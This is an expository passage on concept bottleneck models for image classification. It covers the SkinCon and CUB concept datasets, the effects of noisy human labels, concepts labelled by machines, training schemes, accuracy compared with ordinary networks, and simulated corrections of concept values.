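SkinCon covers many diseases, while earlier medical datasets with many concept labels each covered only one, such as osteoarthritis or melanoma. Two dermatologists selected its concepts from the standard terms of their field, according to *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025). The concepts include "plaque", a raised, flat-topped patch, and "scale", flaking skin.

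Dermatologists used the 48 concepts to label 3,230 photographs from Fitzpatrick 17k and 656 from Diverse Dermatology Images. The second collection has a wide range of skin tones and lets researchers test a model on pictures from another source. Each photograph has its own labels, which is necessary because the same disease can look different on two patients.

Furby and colleagues trained their model on only the 22 of the 48 concepts that appear in at least 50 photographs. All three datasets lost many concepts because those concepts were rare. A network can't learn much from a dozen examples, but a rare sign may settle a difficult case.

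### What happens when labels are wrong

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could tolerate errors in human labels in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*. They flipped each concept label with a fixed probability, changing "present" to "absent" or the reverse, and trained the usual bird model on the altered labels.

| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy | Species accuracy after correcting every concept |
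|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

With 40% of the labels flipped, the model predicted 85.4% of the concepts correctly but rarely identified the bird correctly. Even with every concept corrected, it was less accurate than a model whose labels had not been flipped and whose concepts had not been corrected.

Concept accuracy looks good here partly because most birds lack most of the attributes. Suppose 200 of 1,000 photographs show a yellow belly. If 40% of the labels flip, 120 of those 200 keep the label "present", and 320 of the other 800 wrongly gain it. Only 120 of the 440 photographs labelled yellow-bellied, or 27%, actually show a yellow belly. The model can still score well on average by predicting "absent" most of the time, but those predictions do little to distinguish species.

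Park and colleagues found that the damage was concentrated in about 23% of the concepts. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy on these fell to 39.6%, while accuracy on the rest was still 98.6%. The affected concepts were also the most important ones, since for 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the largest weights were all among them.

Flipped labels did less harm on Animals with Attributes 2, a successor to the animal collection of Lampert and colleagues. Accuracy fell from 86.5% to 82.3% with 20% of the labels flipped, and to 41.9% with 40%. In the bird experiment, wrong species labels did much less harm than wrong concept labels. Park and colleagues also tried a training method that favours networks whose error barely rises when they are changed slightly. It raised species accuracy from 50.4% to 54.2% with 20% of labels flipped, but made almost no difference with 40%.

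Human labellers make some mistakes more often than others. They are more likely to confuse buff with brown than a sparrow with a duck. Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, tried to imitate this using the confidence ratings from 1 to 4 that CUB workers gave their labels. They flipped 10% of the labels with the highest rating, then 20%, 30% and 40% of those with each lower rating.

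The standard model's species accuracy fell only from 75.3% to 73.3%, but its concept predictions worsened more. The chance that it scored a random picture with an attribute higher than a random one without it fell from about 94% to 88%.

This result is much milder than what Park and colleagues found for birds, even with only 10% of labels flipped. One possible reason is that Penaloza and colleagues trained both parts of the model jointly and left the species labels intact. Joint training can make up for bad concept labels through leakage. If so, the steady species accuracy is weak evidence that the concept values still match their names.

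Penaloza and colleagues also changed the training rule. Under the new rule, the model draws a value for each concept at random from its own prediction, and learns from the recorded label only when the drawn value differs from it. Suppose the model gives the recorded value a probability of 0.6. Ordinary training pushes the model towards that value with a strength of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The new rule multiplies this by the chance of a mismatch, also 0.4, so the average push is 0.16. Wrong labels therefore do less damage while the model's predictions are uncertain. With the confidence-based errors, species accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 80.0% with the original labels.

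Neither experiment measures how many CUB labels are wrong, but Penaloza and colleagues give reasons to expect errors in any such dataset. They cite a finding that 12% of ImageNet's animal test pictures have the wrong label, even though each picture needs only one. Training adds more errors because developers routinely crop pictures at random to give the network more variety, and a picture keeps the label "notched tail" even if the crop cuts off the tail.

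### Letting models supply the concepts

To avoid using human labellers, developers prompt a language model for visible features that would help identify each class, and filter the results. A vision-language model, trained on pictures paired with text, then scores how well each feature matches each picture.

CLIP, a common choice for scoring how well a phrase fits a picture, converts each into a list of numbers called an embedding. The more closely the two embeddings point in the same direction, the higher the score. LaBo, the system in *Language in a Bottle* (2022), passes these scores straight to the label predictor. The label-free concept bottleneck model of Oikarinen and colleagues trains its own concept predictor to reproduce them. VLG-CBM uses Grounding DINO, a detector that draws a box around whatever matches the phrase, which gives both a yes-or-no label and a location.

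The language model's suggestions vary in quality. Debole and colleagues found "a Mohs hardness of 10" among the bird concepts of the label-free model, and "a trackpad or mouse" among those of VLG-CBM. Other concepts describe a bird's song, which a photograph can't show. For *Language in a Bottle*, 477 Mechanical Turk workers checked whether the concepts were true and whether they matched the pictures. The check used three workers for each concept and cost $2,100.

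The lists are also long. For birds, the label-free model used 370 concepts, VLG-CBM 723 and LaBo at least 2,000. *AnyBottle* (2026) argues that such bottlenecks are larger than any prediction needs and harder to inspect. Its method adds concepts one at a time from a pool of candidates, each time choosing the one that best explains the model's remaining mistakes.

Machine labels can also depend on the class that the model is supposed to predict. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, have a language model list concepts for each class, then run a detector on every training picture, searching only for the concepts listed for that picture's class. If "yellow belly" isn't on the crow list, no picture of a crow can receive that label, whatever it shows. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) guards against a related bias by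 spreading the examples with and without each concept across the classes.

### Machine labels against human ones

Debole and colleagues gave the machines the same concepts that people had labelled, to compare human and machine labels fairly. They measured precision, the share of a machine's labels that match the human labels, and recall, the share of the human labels that the machine found.

The results varied widely with the type of picture. On pictures of birds, Grounding DINO reached 97% precision and 90% recall. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes, the best system was LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, which reached 69% precision and 67% recall. On computer-drawn shapes, whose correct labels were unambiguous, the best precision was 32%. Debole and colleagues suspect these pictures were too unlike the photographs the models had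 learned from.

The figures for LLaVA and CLIP need care because both models had help. The question to LLaVA began by giving the picture's class. For birds, LLaVA could therefore have answered from general knowledge of the species with little use of the picture, and class-level labels would favour such answers. For CLIP, Debole and colleagues fitted a small classifier for each concept to turn the model's embeddings into yes-or-no labels.

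The human labels are also open to question. The face attributes include "attractive" and "big nose", and a machine label that differs from a person's on these is not necessarily wrong. The systems tested were also small or old by the standards of late 2026. Debole and colleagues point out that larger models might label better, though they would need more computation.

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, then asked how far a small number of human labels would go. They took 340 training pictures with human concept labels and used embeddings to extend those labels to all the others. For a new picture, the method relies most on the labelled pictures whose embeddings are closest. It measures the similarity of pictures a and b as

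k(a, b) = α² exp(−d² / 2ρ²),

where d is the distance between their embeddings, α² is the greatest possible similarity, and ρ controls how quickly similarity fades. At a distance of ρ it is 61% of the maximum, and at three times that distance it is about 1%. The method also estimates its own uncertainty, which Debole and colleagues used to decide which concepts people should label next.

The table gives the F1 score for concepts, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for perfect predictions. The embeddings came from the networks CLIP and DINO.

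| Source of concept labels | Birds | Faces | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, all training pictures | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| People, 340 pictures | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Machines only, best of three systems | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| People, 340 pictures, extended with CLIP | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| People, 340 pictures, extended with DINO | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

On birds and skin lesions, 340 labelled pictures were enough to match or beat a model with human labels for every picture. The embeddings partly explain this result, since the fully labelled model used a different network. The bird task may also suit the method, because photographs of one species tend to have similar embeddings, and class-level labels give them identical concepts. On faces, where each picture has its own labels, full human labelling still gave clearly better results.

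Machine labels did worst on skin lesions. The seven concepts there are types of lesion, which an untrained person could not identify either.

A model can also predict the right class from poor concepts. On birds, the label-free system scored 0.67 for species, close to the 0.69 of the model with full human labels, but it scored only 0.48 for concepts, compared with 0.86 for the other model. Species scores alone therefore show little of the benefit of human labels.

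### Are human labellers still needed?

The cost argument for automating labelling is strongest where the work takes expertise. At the rate Kumar and colleagues paid for face labels, the 3.7 million bird labels, which needed no expertise, would have cost less than $3,000, not much more than the check on LaBo's machine-written concepts. By contrast, SkinCon's main set required about 155,000 judgements, which would take dermatologists more than 200 hours at an assumed five seconds each. A new task also needs a new set of labels, and most tasks have none. Shi and colleagues give both the expense and the scarcity of labels as reasons for automating the work.

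The argument for accurate concept values is that a wrong one misleads whoever reads it, even when the final label is right. Skirzyński and colleagues found that the source of the values also affects whether corrections help. In an artificial task about robots, one model was right 84.5% of the time. Correcting at most one uncertain concept per robot raised accuracy to 91.8% with perfect values and 88.6% with an expert's, but lowered it to 83.9% with a language model's. In another setting, the language model's values raised accuracy from 77.6% to 80.5%.

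These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because *Concepts Worth Having* shows that developers can keep most of the accuracy while paying for only a few hundred labelled pictures. The machine-only results are weakest on skin lesions, where the expense of human labels is hardest to avoid. Better vision-language models may well close that gap, but researchers will need pictures labelled by specialists to find out. Debole and colleagues left systems that discover their own concepts out of the comparison because there were no human labels for those concepts to check the predictions against.

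## Accuracy compared with ordinary image classifiers

How developers train a model on concept labels affects its accuracy. In the first experiments, in 2020, concept bottleneck models were a few percentage points less accurate than ordinary classifiers on birds and no less accurate on knee x-rays. In comparisons from 2026, the loss in accuracy ranged from zero to more than 20 points, depending on the images and the concept list.

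### Three ways to train the model

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the outputs move away from the recorded labels. A concept bottleneck model has a label loss, L_Y, which compares the predicted label with the recorded one, and a concept loss, L_C, which does the same for a single concept. Koh and colleagues used the squared difference for knees and cross-entropy for birds. Cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded answer, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.3.

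The experiments compared three training schemes. In the formulas, cᵢⱼ is the recorded value of concept j in training picture i.

Independent training fits the two parts separately. The concept predictor g learns from the pictures, and the label predictor f learns from the recorded concepts:

g minimises Σᵢ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ), and f minimises Σᵢ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ).

During training, f only ever receives recorded values. In use it receives g's predictions, mistakes included.

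Sequential training fits g in the same way, then trains f on what g predicts:

f minimises Σᵢ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ).

This lets f adapt to g's typical errors. If g tends to return only 0.4 for clearly visible red wing patches, f can learn to treat 0.4 as strong evidence for a red-winged blackbird.

Joint training fits both parts at once:

f and g minimise Σᵢ [L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)].

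The weight λ sets how much the concept loss counts relative to the label loss. Suppose one version of a model has a label loss of 1.0 and a total concept loss of 0.5, while another has a label loss of 0.7 and a total concept loss of 2.5. With λ = 1, the combined losses are 1.5 and 3.2, so training favours the first version, which predicts the concepts better. With λ = 0.01, they are about 1.0 and 0.7, so training favours the second, which predicts the label better.

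At λ = 0 the concept labels have no effect, and the result is a standard model. As λ becomes very large, joint training approaches sequential training. At values in between, g can adjust its concept values to improve f's predictions, which is one way leakage can arise.

Koh and colleagues used pictures held out from training to choose λ. Among the values that kept concept accuracy high, they picked the one with the best label accuracy, which was 1 for knees and 0.01 for birds. Although 0.01 is small, the formula adds up 112 concept losses for birds, so their combined weight is 1.12.

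### The first results

The table gives the errors that Koh and colleagues measured on test images. The knee figures are root mean square errors, meaning the square root of the average squared error. Knee grades run from 0 to 3 after the two lowest were merged, and a typical error is a little under half a grade. The knee concepts are standardised, so an error of 1 is one standard deviation.

| Model | Bird species error | Bird concept error | Knee grade error | Knee concept error |
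|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Standard | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe) | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) |
| Standard, also trained to predict concepts | 16.2% | – | 0.425 | – |

On birds, the joint model mislabelled 2.4 more photographs per hundred than the standard model, and the other two mislabelled 6.5 and 6.8 more. On knees, the sequential and joint models had about 5% less error than the standard model, a difference well outside the variation between repeated training runs. The independent model's small advantage was within that variation.

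The standard model in this comparison had a layer as narrow as the bottleneck, which might have reduced its accuracy. Koh and colleagues therefore also trained one without the narrow layer, and its errors were almost the same, at 17.3% and 0.443.

The last row of the table shows the effect of training with concept labels without requiring the final prediction to pass through the concepts. On birds this network was the most accurate of all, so the concept labels improved accuracy but the bottleneck reduced it. On knees it came close to the best bottleneck models, which suggests that much of their advantage came from learning from the extra labels.

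Accuracy also depends on whether f receives the concepts as logits or probabilities. The joint bird model in the table passes logits to f. When Koh and colleagues passed probabilities instead, the species error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They suspect that squeezing the values into the range from 0 to 1 makes training harder.

### Reading concepts from a standard model

If a standard network learned the concepts without being trained on them, developers could keep its accuracy and read the concepts with a probe. Koh and colleagues tested whether one does by using linear probes, each of which predicts one concept from a weighted sum of the network's internal values.

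For birds, the probes got about 10 of the 112 concepts wrong per photograph, compared with about 4 for the bottleneck models. Their F1 score was 0.77, compared with 0.92 for the bottleneck models. For knees, Koh and colleagues tried a probe after every block of the network. The best had an error of 0.68, compared with about 0.53 for the bottleneck models, and its predictions had an average correlation of 0.72 with the recorded concepts, compared with 0.84. Probes did no better on a self-explaining neural network, which learns its own features without concept labels, through training that favours interpretable ones.

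A more flexible probe might recover more, but the result is a good reason to train directly on concepts when developers already know which ones their users need.

### Why knees and birds came out differently

The ten knee concepts contain most of the information a model needs, because radiologists use them to grade knees. For birds, a standard network can also use posture or fine plumage texture, which the list of bird concepts leaves out.

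The bird model of Park, Mun and colleagues reached 99.8% accuracy once every concept was corrected, so most of its errors come from predicting the concepts wrongly. Some of those concepts aren't visible in the photograph.

The knee concept labels, which are assigned image by image, also give the model information that the grade does not. The bird labels are the same for every photograph of a species, so they show which species resemble each other but add nothing about an individual photograph.

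Concept labels reduced the training data needed much more for knee X-rays than for birds. On knees, the sequential model trained on about a quarter of the data was as accurate as the standard model trained on all of it. On birds, the joint model was only slightly more accurate than the standard model when data was scarce, and less accurate otherwise.

Training a concept bottleneck model on a quarter of the x-rays takes more labels than training an ordinary classifier on all of them. The full training set had 21,340 observations with one grade each. A quarter of them, with ten concept scores and a grade each, have nearly 59,000 labels. Koh and colleagues argue that this can still be worthwhile in medicine, where a new x-ray may require an invasive or expensive procedure but a doctor who is already reading one can record a few more findings with little extra effort.

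### A bound on the error

Koh and colleagues also analysed a much simpler setting to work out when concepts should help. The input x is a list of d random numbers. Each of k concepts is a weighted sum of those numbers plus random noise of variance σC², and the label is a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise of variance σY². An independent bottleneck fits one linear regression from x to the concepts and another from the concepts to the label. The standard model fits a single regression from x to the label.

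No model can predict the noise, so both have some error that is unavoidable. The excess error is what a model adds to this because it has to estimate its weights from limited data. As the number of training examples n grows, the ratio of the two excess errors satisfies

excess error of bottleneck / excess error of standard model ≤ ((k/d)σY² + σC²) / (σY² + σC²).

With k = 10 concepts, d = 1,000 input numbers, σY² = 1 and σC² = 0.1, k/d is 0.01 and the bound is (0.01 + 0.1) / (1 + 0.1) = 0.1. The bottleneck model therefore has at most a tenth of the standard model's excess error.

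The standard model estimates 1,000 weights from a label with a noise variance of 1.1, which adds an error of about 1,000 × 1.1 / n = 1,100/n. In the bottleneck model, predicting the concepts from the input adds about 1,000 × 0.1 / n = 100/n, because the concepts are much less noisy than the label. Predicting the label from the ten concepts adds at most 10 × 1 / n = 10/n, for a total of at most about 110/n.

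If the two noise variances are swapped, so that σC² = 1 and σY² = 0.1, the bound is 0.91 and the guaranteed advantage almost disappears. The advantage also matters less with more data. In the first case, with 11,000 examples, the total mean squared error is about 1.21 for the standard model and 1.11 for the bottleneck, and 1.1 of each is unavoidable.

The assumptions favour the bottleneck. All relationships are linear, and the inputs are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. The weight vectors for different concepts are perpendicular and have length one, and the label's weight vector also has length one. Each of the bottleneck's two regressions has its own n examples, so the bottleneck learns from 2n in total. Most importantly, the input affects the label only through the listed concepts. Because no concept is missing, the bound never exceeds 1 as long as there are no more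 concepts than inputs, so the theory can't explain the loss of accuracy on birds.

### Changing the background

Ordinary accuracy tests use photographs much like those in training, so a model scores better if it learns that ducks tend to be on water. Koh and colleagues built a dataset called TravelingBirds to test models when such associations no longer hold. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background. In the training images, they gave each species its own kind of place, so a black-billed cuckoo might always appear on a forest path. They reassigned the places for the test images, where the cuckoo might appear in a coffee shop.

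The standard model misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent models and 49.6% for the sequential model. Sharing concepts between species helped because it made the background less useful for predicting each concept. Each species appeared against one kind of background in training, but every concept on the bird list belongs to at least ten species, so "black wing" appeared against at least ten kinds of background.

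The bottleneck models still misidentified about half the birds and got around 7% of the concepts wrong, twice the concept error rate on the original photographs. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and do not expect an arbitrary list of concepts to give the same protection against changes in background. A list that included "perched on a branch", for example, could lead the model to rely on the background again.

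A later test supports the explanation. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) compared several designs on the same dataset, without corrections. Plain concept bottleneck models did better on the changed backgrounds than MixCEM, a design that gives the label predictor more information about each concept than a single number. The extra information can include the background. The plain models lost this advantage when the test used an incomplete concept list.

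### Accuracy in 2026

Results from different papers are hard to compare, even when they use the same dataset. The ordinary network correctly identified 81.7% of CUB birds in one 2026 paper and 91.9% in another. A concept model that scored 80% would nearly match the first network but fall about 12 points short of the second. It is more useful to compare models that the same researchers trained on the same pictures.

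In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026) compared a basic concept bottleneck model with an unrestricted network. They used the full concept lists for birds and animals, then repeated the test with some concepts missing. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison and added aPY, a dataset of everyday objects that originated with Farhadi and colleagues. The table shows the basic models from both papers. For Galliamov and colleagues, this is the jointly trained model that passes probabilities to f.

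| Source | Pictures | Concept bottleneck | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Santis and colleagues | Birds | 68.6% | 81.7% |
| De Santis and colleagues | Birds, concepts missing | 54.6% | 81.3% |
| De Santis and colleagues | Animals | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| De Santis and colleagues | Animals, concepts missing | 74.2% | 97.6% |
| Galliamov and colleagues | Birds | 70.8% | 91.9% |
| Galliamov and colleagues | Animals | 87.6% | 89.3% |
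| Galliamov and colleagues | Everyday objects | 79.7% | 86.6% |

The 50 animals are easy to separate with 85 concepts, and on them the bottleneck lowers accuracy little or not at all compared with an ordinary classifier. Removing concepts from the list lowers accuracy by 23 points. The 200 bird species are harder to separate, and the bottleneck model is much less accurate than an ordinary classifier even with the full list.

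A more powerful label predictor does not close these gaps. When De Santis and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a small neural network, accuracy rose only from 68.6% to 70.4% on birds, and from 74.2% to 74.5% on animals with concepts missing. Accuracy in the second case rose to 97.3% when the model had two weighted sums and a selector that uses the image to choose between them. However, the selector is an ordinary network that nobody can interpret, and its choice can carry information that the concepts lack.

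Concept embedding models make a similar trade-off. They give f a list of learned numbers for each concept instead of one value, so f is no longer limited to what a person can read. In the same experiments, they correctly identified 81.8% of the birds, matching the ordinary network.

Galliamov and colleagues kept the readable concept values and penalized the model during training for retaining information about the picture that those values do not need. The basic model's accuracy rose from 79.7% to 86.0% on everyday objects, almost matching the ordinary network, but only from 70.8% to 72.7% on birds. Their best accuracy on birds with any design was 77.8%, 14 points below the ordinary network.

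Park compared several recent designs on bird images, using the same image network for each. The basic concept bottleneck model classified 67.5% of images correctly, and Park's own design was the most accurate at 72.4%. Park's design passes only zeros and ones to the class predictor f, but takes into account which concepts tend to occur together. Park did not report the accuracy of an ordinary network, so it is unclear how much this design narrows the gap between concept bottleneck models and ordinary classifiers.

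All of these basic models are less accurate than Koh and colleagues' joint model, which classified 80.1% of the birds correctly in 2020. Park used a smaller image network and trained it on 4,796 photographs, whereas Koh and colleagues retrained their final models on about 6,000, including the validation photographs, so the lower accuracy does not mean the field has gone backwards.

How researchers split the photographs into training and test sets can also distort a score. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) warns that a random split of CUB can let test pictures influence the choice of model. On the official split, its sequentially trained model reached 73.75% accuracy with all 112 concepts and 72.09% with only 16, so using far fewer concepts may reduce accuracy very little.

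Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) advise against reading much into differences in accuracy on the CUB bird dataset. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, they trained classifiers on the concepts that workers had recorded for each photograph, without access to the photograph itself. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds. A joint concept bottleneck model trained on the same image-level labels reached 58.2%, and one trained on class-level labels reached 72.6%. The workers' labels are noisy, so 37.5% is not a strict limit, but a model that scores well above it may be using more than the named concepts.

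### A test where the true concepts are known

With real photographs, it is hard to tell whether a concept model fails because its concept list is incomplete, its labels are wrong or its design is poor. Skirzyński and colleagues built artificial datasets to separate these causes. One is the robot task mentioned earlier, which uses pictures of 7,680 robots of two fictional types, Glorps and Drents. The types differ in the shapes of body parts such as heads, hands and feet. The researchers wrote the rule that links the parts to the type, so they know which concepts matter.

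An ordinary network identified a robot's type 88% of the time. A concept bottleneck model trained on all seven concepts in the rule for robot type was 84.5% accurate. Since no concept was missing, its lower accuracy came from errors in predicting the concepts. It did no better than chance at detecting whether a robot had knees. Correcting every concept raised its accuracy to 92.0%, above the ordinary network's.

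Skirzyński and colleagues then gave the model a list of concepts like one people might draw up from a limited sample. The rule depends on whether a robot's feet are pointy or flat, and each kind comes in five varieties. The training pictures showed only six of the ten varieties, and the list had a separate concept for each of those six. In the test, 40% of the robots had feet of a variety not on the list. Accuracy fell to 77.6%, and correcting every concept raised it only to 85.7%. The corrected model correctly classified 92% of the robots with familiar feet and 77% of the others, because it had no concept for the unfamiliar feet.

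An incomplete list of concepts lowered accuracy by about seven points, on top of the three or four lost to poor detection, and only the detection errors could be corrected. Accuracy was lower still with concepts from automated pipelines, at 72% to 74% for the basic model before any correction.

The task in the second dataset, deciding whether a completed Sudoku board is valid, suits a bottleneck very well. A board is valid if each of its 27 rows, columns and blocks contains every digit once, and these 27 conditions are the concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues let each model pass boards to a person but required 99% accuracy on the boards it classified itself. The basic concept model could classify 79.8% of the boards at that accuracy, compared with 2.6% for an ordinary network. The concept model learned each condition from its own label, while the ordinary network had to learn the whole rule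 from a single yes or no per board.

The same structure makes the concept model sensitive to small errors. A valid board passes only if all 27 predictions are right. If each is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, the model rejects 1 − 0.99²⁷, or 24%, of valid boards. At an error rate of 3%, it rejects 56%. Making the pictures blurrier lowered the accuracy of each concept prediction by only a few points, but it reduced the share of boards that the model could judge from 79.8% to 58.8%.

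### What accuracy leaves open

Nobody used the models in these tests, but the scores show how many mistakes a user would have to correct for a concept bottleneck model to match a standard one. The joint bird model of Koh and colleagues had an error of 19.9%, against 17.5% for the standard model, so a user would have to correct about one in eight of the joint model's mistakes without spoiling any correct answers. For the bird models of De Santis and colleagues, the figure is about two in five. Accuracy tests don't measure whether people can do this or how long it would take them.

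Some models also gain accuracy by using explanations that are too long to be useful. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (Bénard, Arfib and colleagues, 2026) cites a model that sorts pictures into ten classes using about 50 concepts per class. Few people would check 50 values before accepting a label, but an accuracy table doesn't account for the length of the explanation.

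The choice of task also matters. Skirzyński and colleagues point out that in many common benchmarks, including CUB, nobody has a clear practical reason to correct a concept. A radiologist may need to know why a model graded a knee as severe. But researchers also use the task of predicting how attractive someone is, and it is less clear who would go through a list of facial features to correct that prediction.

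## Correcting concepts with recorded true values

Asking experts to correct thousands of predictions would be slow and expensive, so researchers usually simulate the corrections. A program replaces some of the model's predicted concept values with those already recorded for the test images, then measures how much more accurate the predicted labels become. Koh and colleagues introduced this test along with their models and found large improvements on both knee and bird images, but the size of the gain depends on how the program replaces the values and where the recorded values come from.

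### The procedure

For each test image x, the concept predictor g runs once. The program then picks a set S of concepts to correct and gives the label predictor f a mixed list. Entry j of the list is

c̃ⱼ = cⱼ (the recorded value) if concept j is in S, and gⱼ(x) (the prediction) if it is not.

The label predictor computes a new label from this list, and the program compares it with the true label. The program starts with no corrections and enlarges S step by step until S includes every concept. Averaging the error over all test images at each step gives a curve of error against the number of corrections.

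The left end of the curve shows the model's error without corrections. At the right end, the program has replaced every predicted concept with its recorded value, so the label depends only on f and those values, not on the image. The middle of the curve matters most in practice, because correcting all 112 concepts for every bird is too much work. How steeply the curve falls there depends partly on which concepts are corrected first, and researchers have since devised better ways of choosing them.

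### Knee x-rays

For knees, Koh and colleagues corrected concepts in the same order for every patient. To set this order, they replaced one concept at a time with its recorded value on x-rays held out from training, then ranked the ten concepts by how much each replacement improved the grades. In the test, the program corrected the top concept first, then the top two, and so on.

Correcting two concepts lowered the root mean square error from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3, roughly halving the average squared error. A single radiologist supplied most of the recorded concept values, whereas at least two read each knee for its severity grade. Koh and colleagues took this as a hint that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but noted that only careful studies with people could show it.

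In the knee test, nobody scored bone spurs or hardened bone for patients who never reached grade 2, and the researchers filled in zeros. If the model correctly detects a small spur in one of these knees, the simulated correction changes the spur's value to zero. This moves the predicted grade closer to the recorded one, because every knee without a score has the lowest grade. Some of the improvement may therefore come from values that depend on the grade and not on the x-ray.

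### Birds

The bird test corrects whole concept groups. If the program picks wing colour, it replaces the values for black wing, brown wing and all the other wing colours together. Koh and colleagues assumed that a person would answer one question by naming the colour, not answer yes or no for each colour.

They corrected the groups in random order because they had retrained the final bird models on the validation photographs, which left no held-out pictures for ranking the groups as they had done for knees. Many of the corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird in question. The error fell substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups.

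Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured how many random corrections it takes to halve the species error. The program had to correct 43 of the 112 concepts when it corrected them one at a time, or 11 of the 28 groups when it corrected each group's concepts together. A group has four concepts on average, so 11 groups contain about 44. Grouping barely changes the number of values that need replacing, but it cuts the number of questions a person would have to answer to about a quarter.

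### Which number means "present"

The independent bird model's f was trained on zeros and ones, so the program can write in a 0 or a 1. The sequential and joint bird models pass logits to f, and the logit of a probability of exactly 1 is infinite. Koh and colleagues therefore used percentiles of the logits that g had produced for each concept on the training pictures. To mark a concept as present, they wrote in the 95th percentile, the value that 95% of those logits fall below, and to mark it as absent, they wrote in the 5th. *Learning to Receive Help* (2023) uses the same rule to keep the new value within the range that g normally produces.

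The blackbird photograph from the start shows how much the choice can matter. The model gave it probabilities of 0.2 for the red wing patch and 0.4 for the yellow head, which correspond to logits of −1.4 and −0.4. Suppose that f now works on logits and computes

score = 0.5 × (red patch logit) − 0.5 × (yellow head logit).

The score is −0.7 + 0.2 = −0.5, so the model again wrongly predicts the yellow-headed blackbird. Suppose also that the logits are spread evenly from 2 to 4 for training pictures with a red patch, and from −6 to −1 for those without one. The 95th percentile of these logits then depends on how common red patches are.

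| Value written in for the red patch | Logit | Score | Probability of red-winged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (as predicted) | −1.4 | −0.50 | 0.38 |
| 95th percentile, if 20% of pictures show a patch | 3.5 | 1.95 | 0.88 |
| 95th percentile, if 4% of pictures show a patch | −1.05 | −0.33 | 0.42 |
| Logit of a 99.9% probability | 6.9 | 3.65 | 0.97 |

If only 4% of the pictures show a patch, the 95th percentile falls among the pictures without one. The corrector marks the patch as present, but f receives a value typical of a bird without one, and the label stays wrong. The bird list comes close to this case. Some of its concepts appear in as few as ten of the 200 species, or about 5% of the pictures, so their 95th percentile falls at the boundary between birds with the feature and birds without it.

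Replacing a logit with a percentile can also weaken a correct prediction because, as *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) points out, the original logit may be more extreme than the percentile. In the example where 20% of pictures show a red patch, a very clear patch might have a logit of 3.9. A person who confirms it would lower the logit to 3.5, the 95th percentile. By definition, 5% of the training pictures lie above that percentile, and here they make up a quarter of the pictures that show a patch.

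Almudévar and colleagues object that the rule ignores how logits are distributed among pictures that share a concept, although the right replacement value depends on that distribution. In their own design, training pulls each concept's value towards 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, so a correction gives f a value close to those it received during training.

The rule for choosing replacement values matters more for some models than for others. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues, 2025) compares several rules on bird images using the area under the accuracy curve, which is roughly the average accuracy over all numbers of corrections. When concepts were chosen for correction at random, a basic model scored 0.893 with either exact zeros and ones or percentiles, and 0.885 with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95. That model's f receives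 only zeros and ones, drawn at random according to the predicted probabilities, so it largely avoids the problem with logits.

The rule made a much larger difference to one of Hoffmann and colleagues' own models, which also adjusts related concepts after each correction. It scored 0.885 with probabilities very close to 0 and 1, but only 0.780 with percentiles. They had trained it with simulated corrections that used the near-certain values, so it had not been trained on percentiles.

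### The gap between predicted and true values

A correction replaces g's predictions, which contain its typical errors, with recorded values, so f receives inputs that may be distributed quite differently. Koh and colleagues use this difference to explain why models with similar accuracy respond so differently to correction.

On knees, the independent model was slightly less accurate than the others without corrections, but it was the most accurate after the program had replaced all ten concepts with their true values. A simplified example shows how both can happen. Suppose that a bone spur scores either 0 or 2, and that the severity grade always equals this score. Suppose also that g's predictions are too close to the middle, at 0.5 for a true 0 and 1.5 for a true 2.

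In sequential training, f learns from these predictions. It can fit them perfectly with grade = 2 × score − 1, which turns 1.5 into 2 and 0.5 into 0. But if someone corrects 1.5 to the true score of 2, the formula gives a grade of 3, so the correction introduces an error. In independent training, f learns from the true scores that grade = score. It then gives a grade of 1.5 before the correction, which is half a grade too low, and the correct grade of 2 afterwards.

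Koh and colleagues and Shin and colleagues both found that independent training also worked best for correction on birds. The joint bird model was the most accurate of the three without corrections, but corrections didn't improve it. A developer who picks the model with the best uncorrected accuracy may therefore pick the one that corrections improve least.

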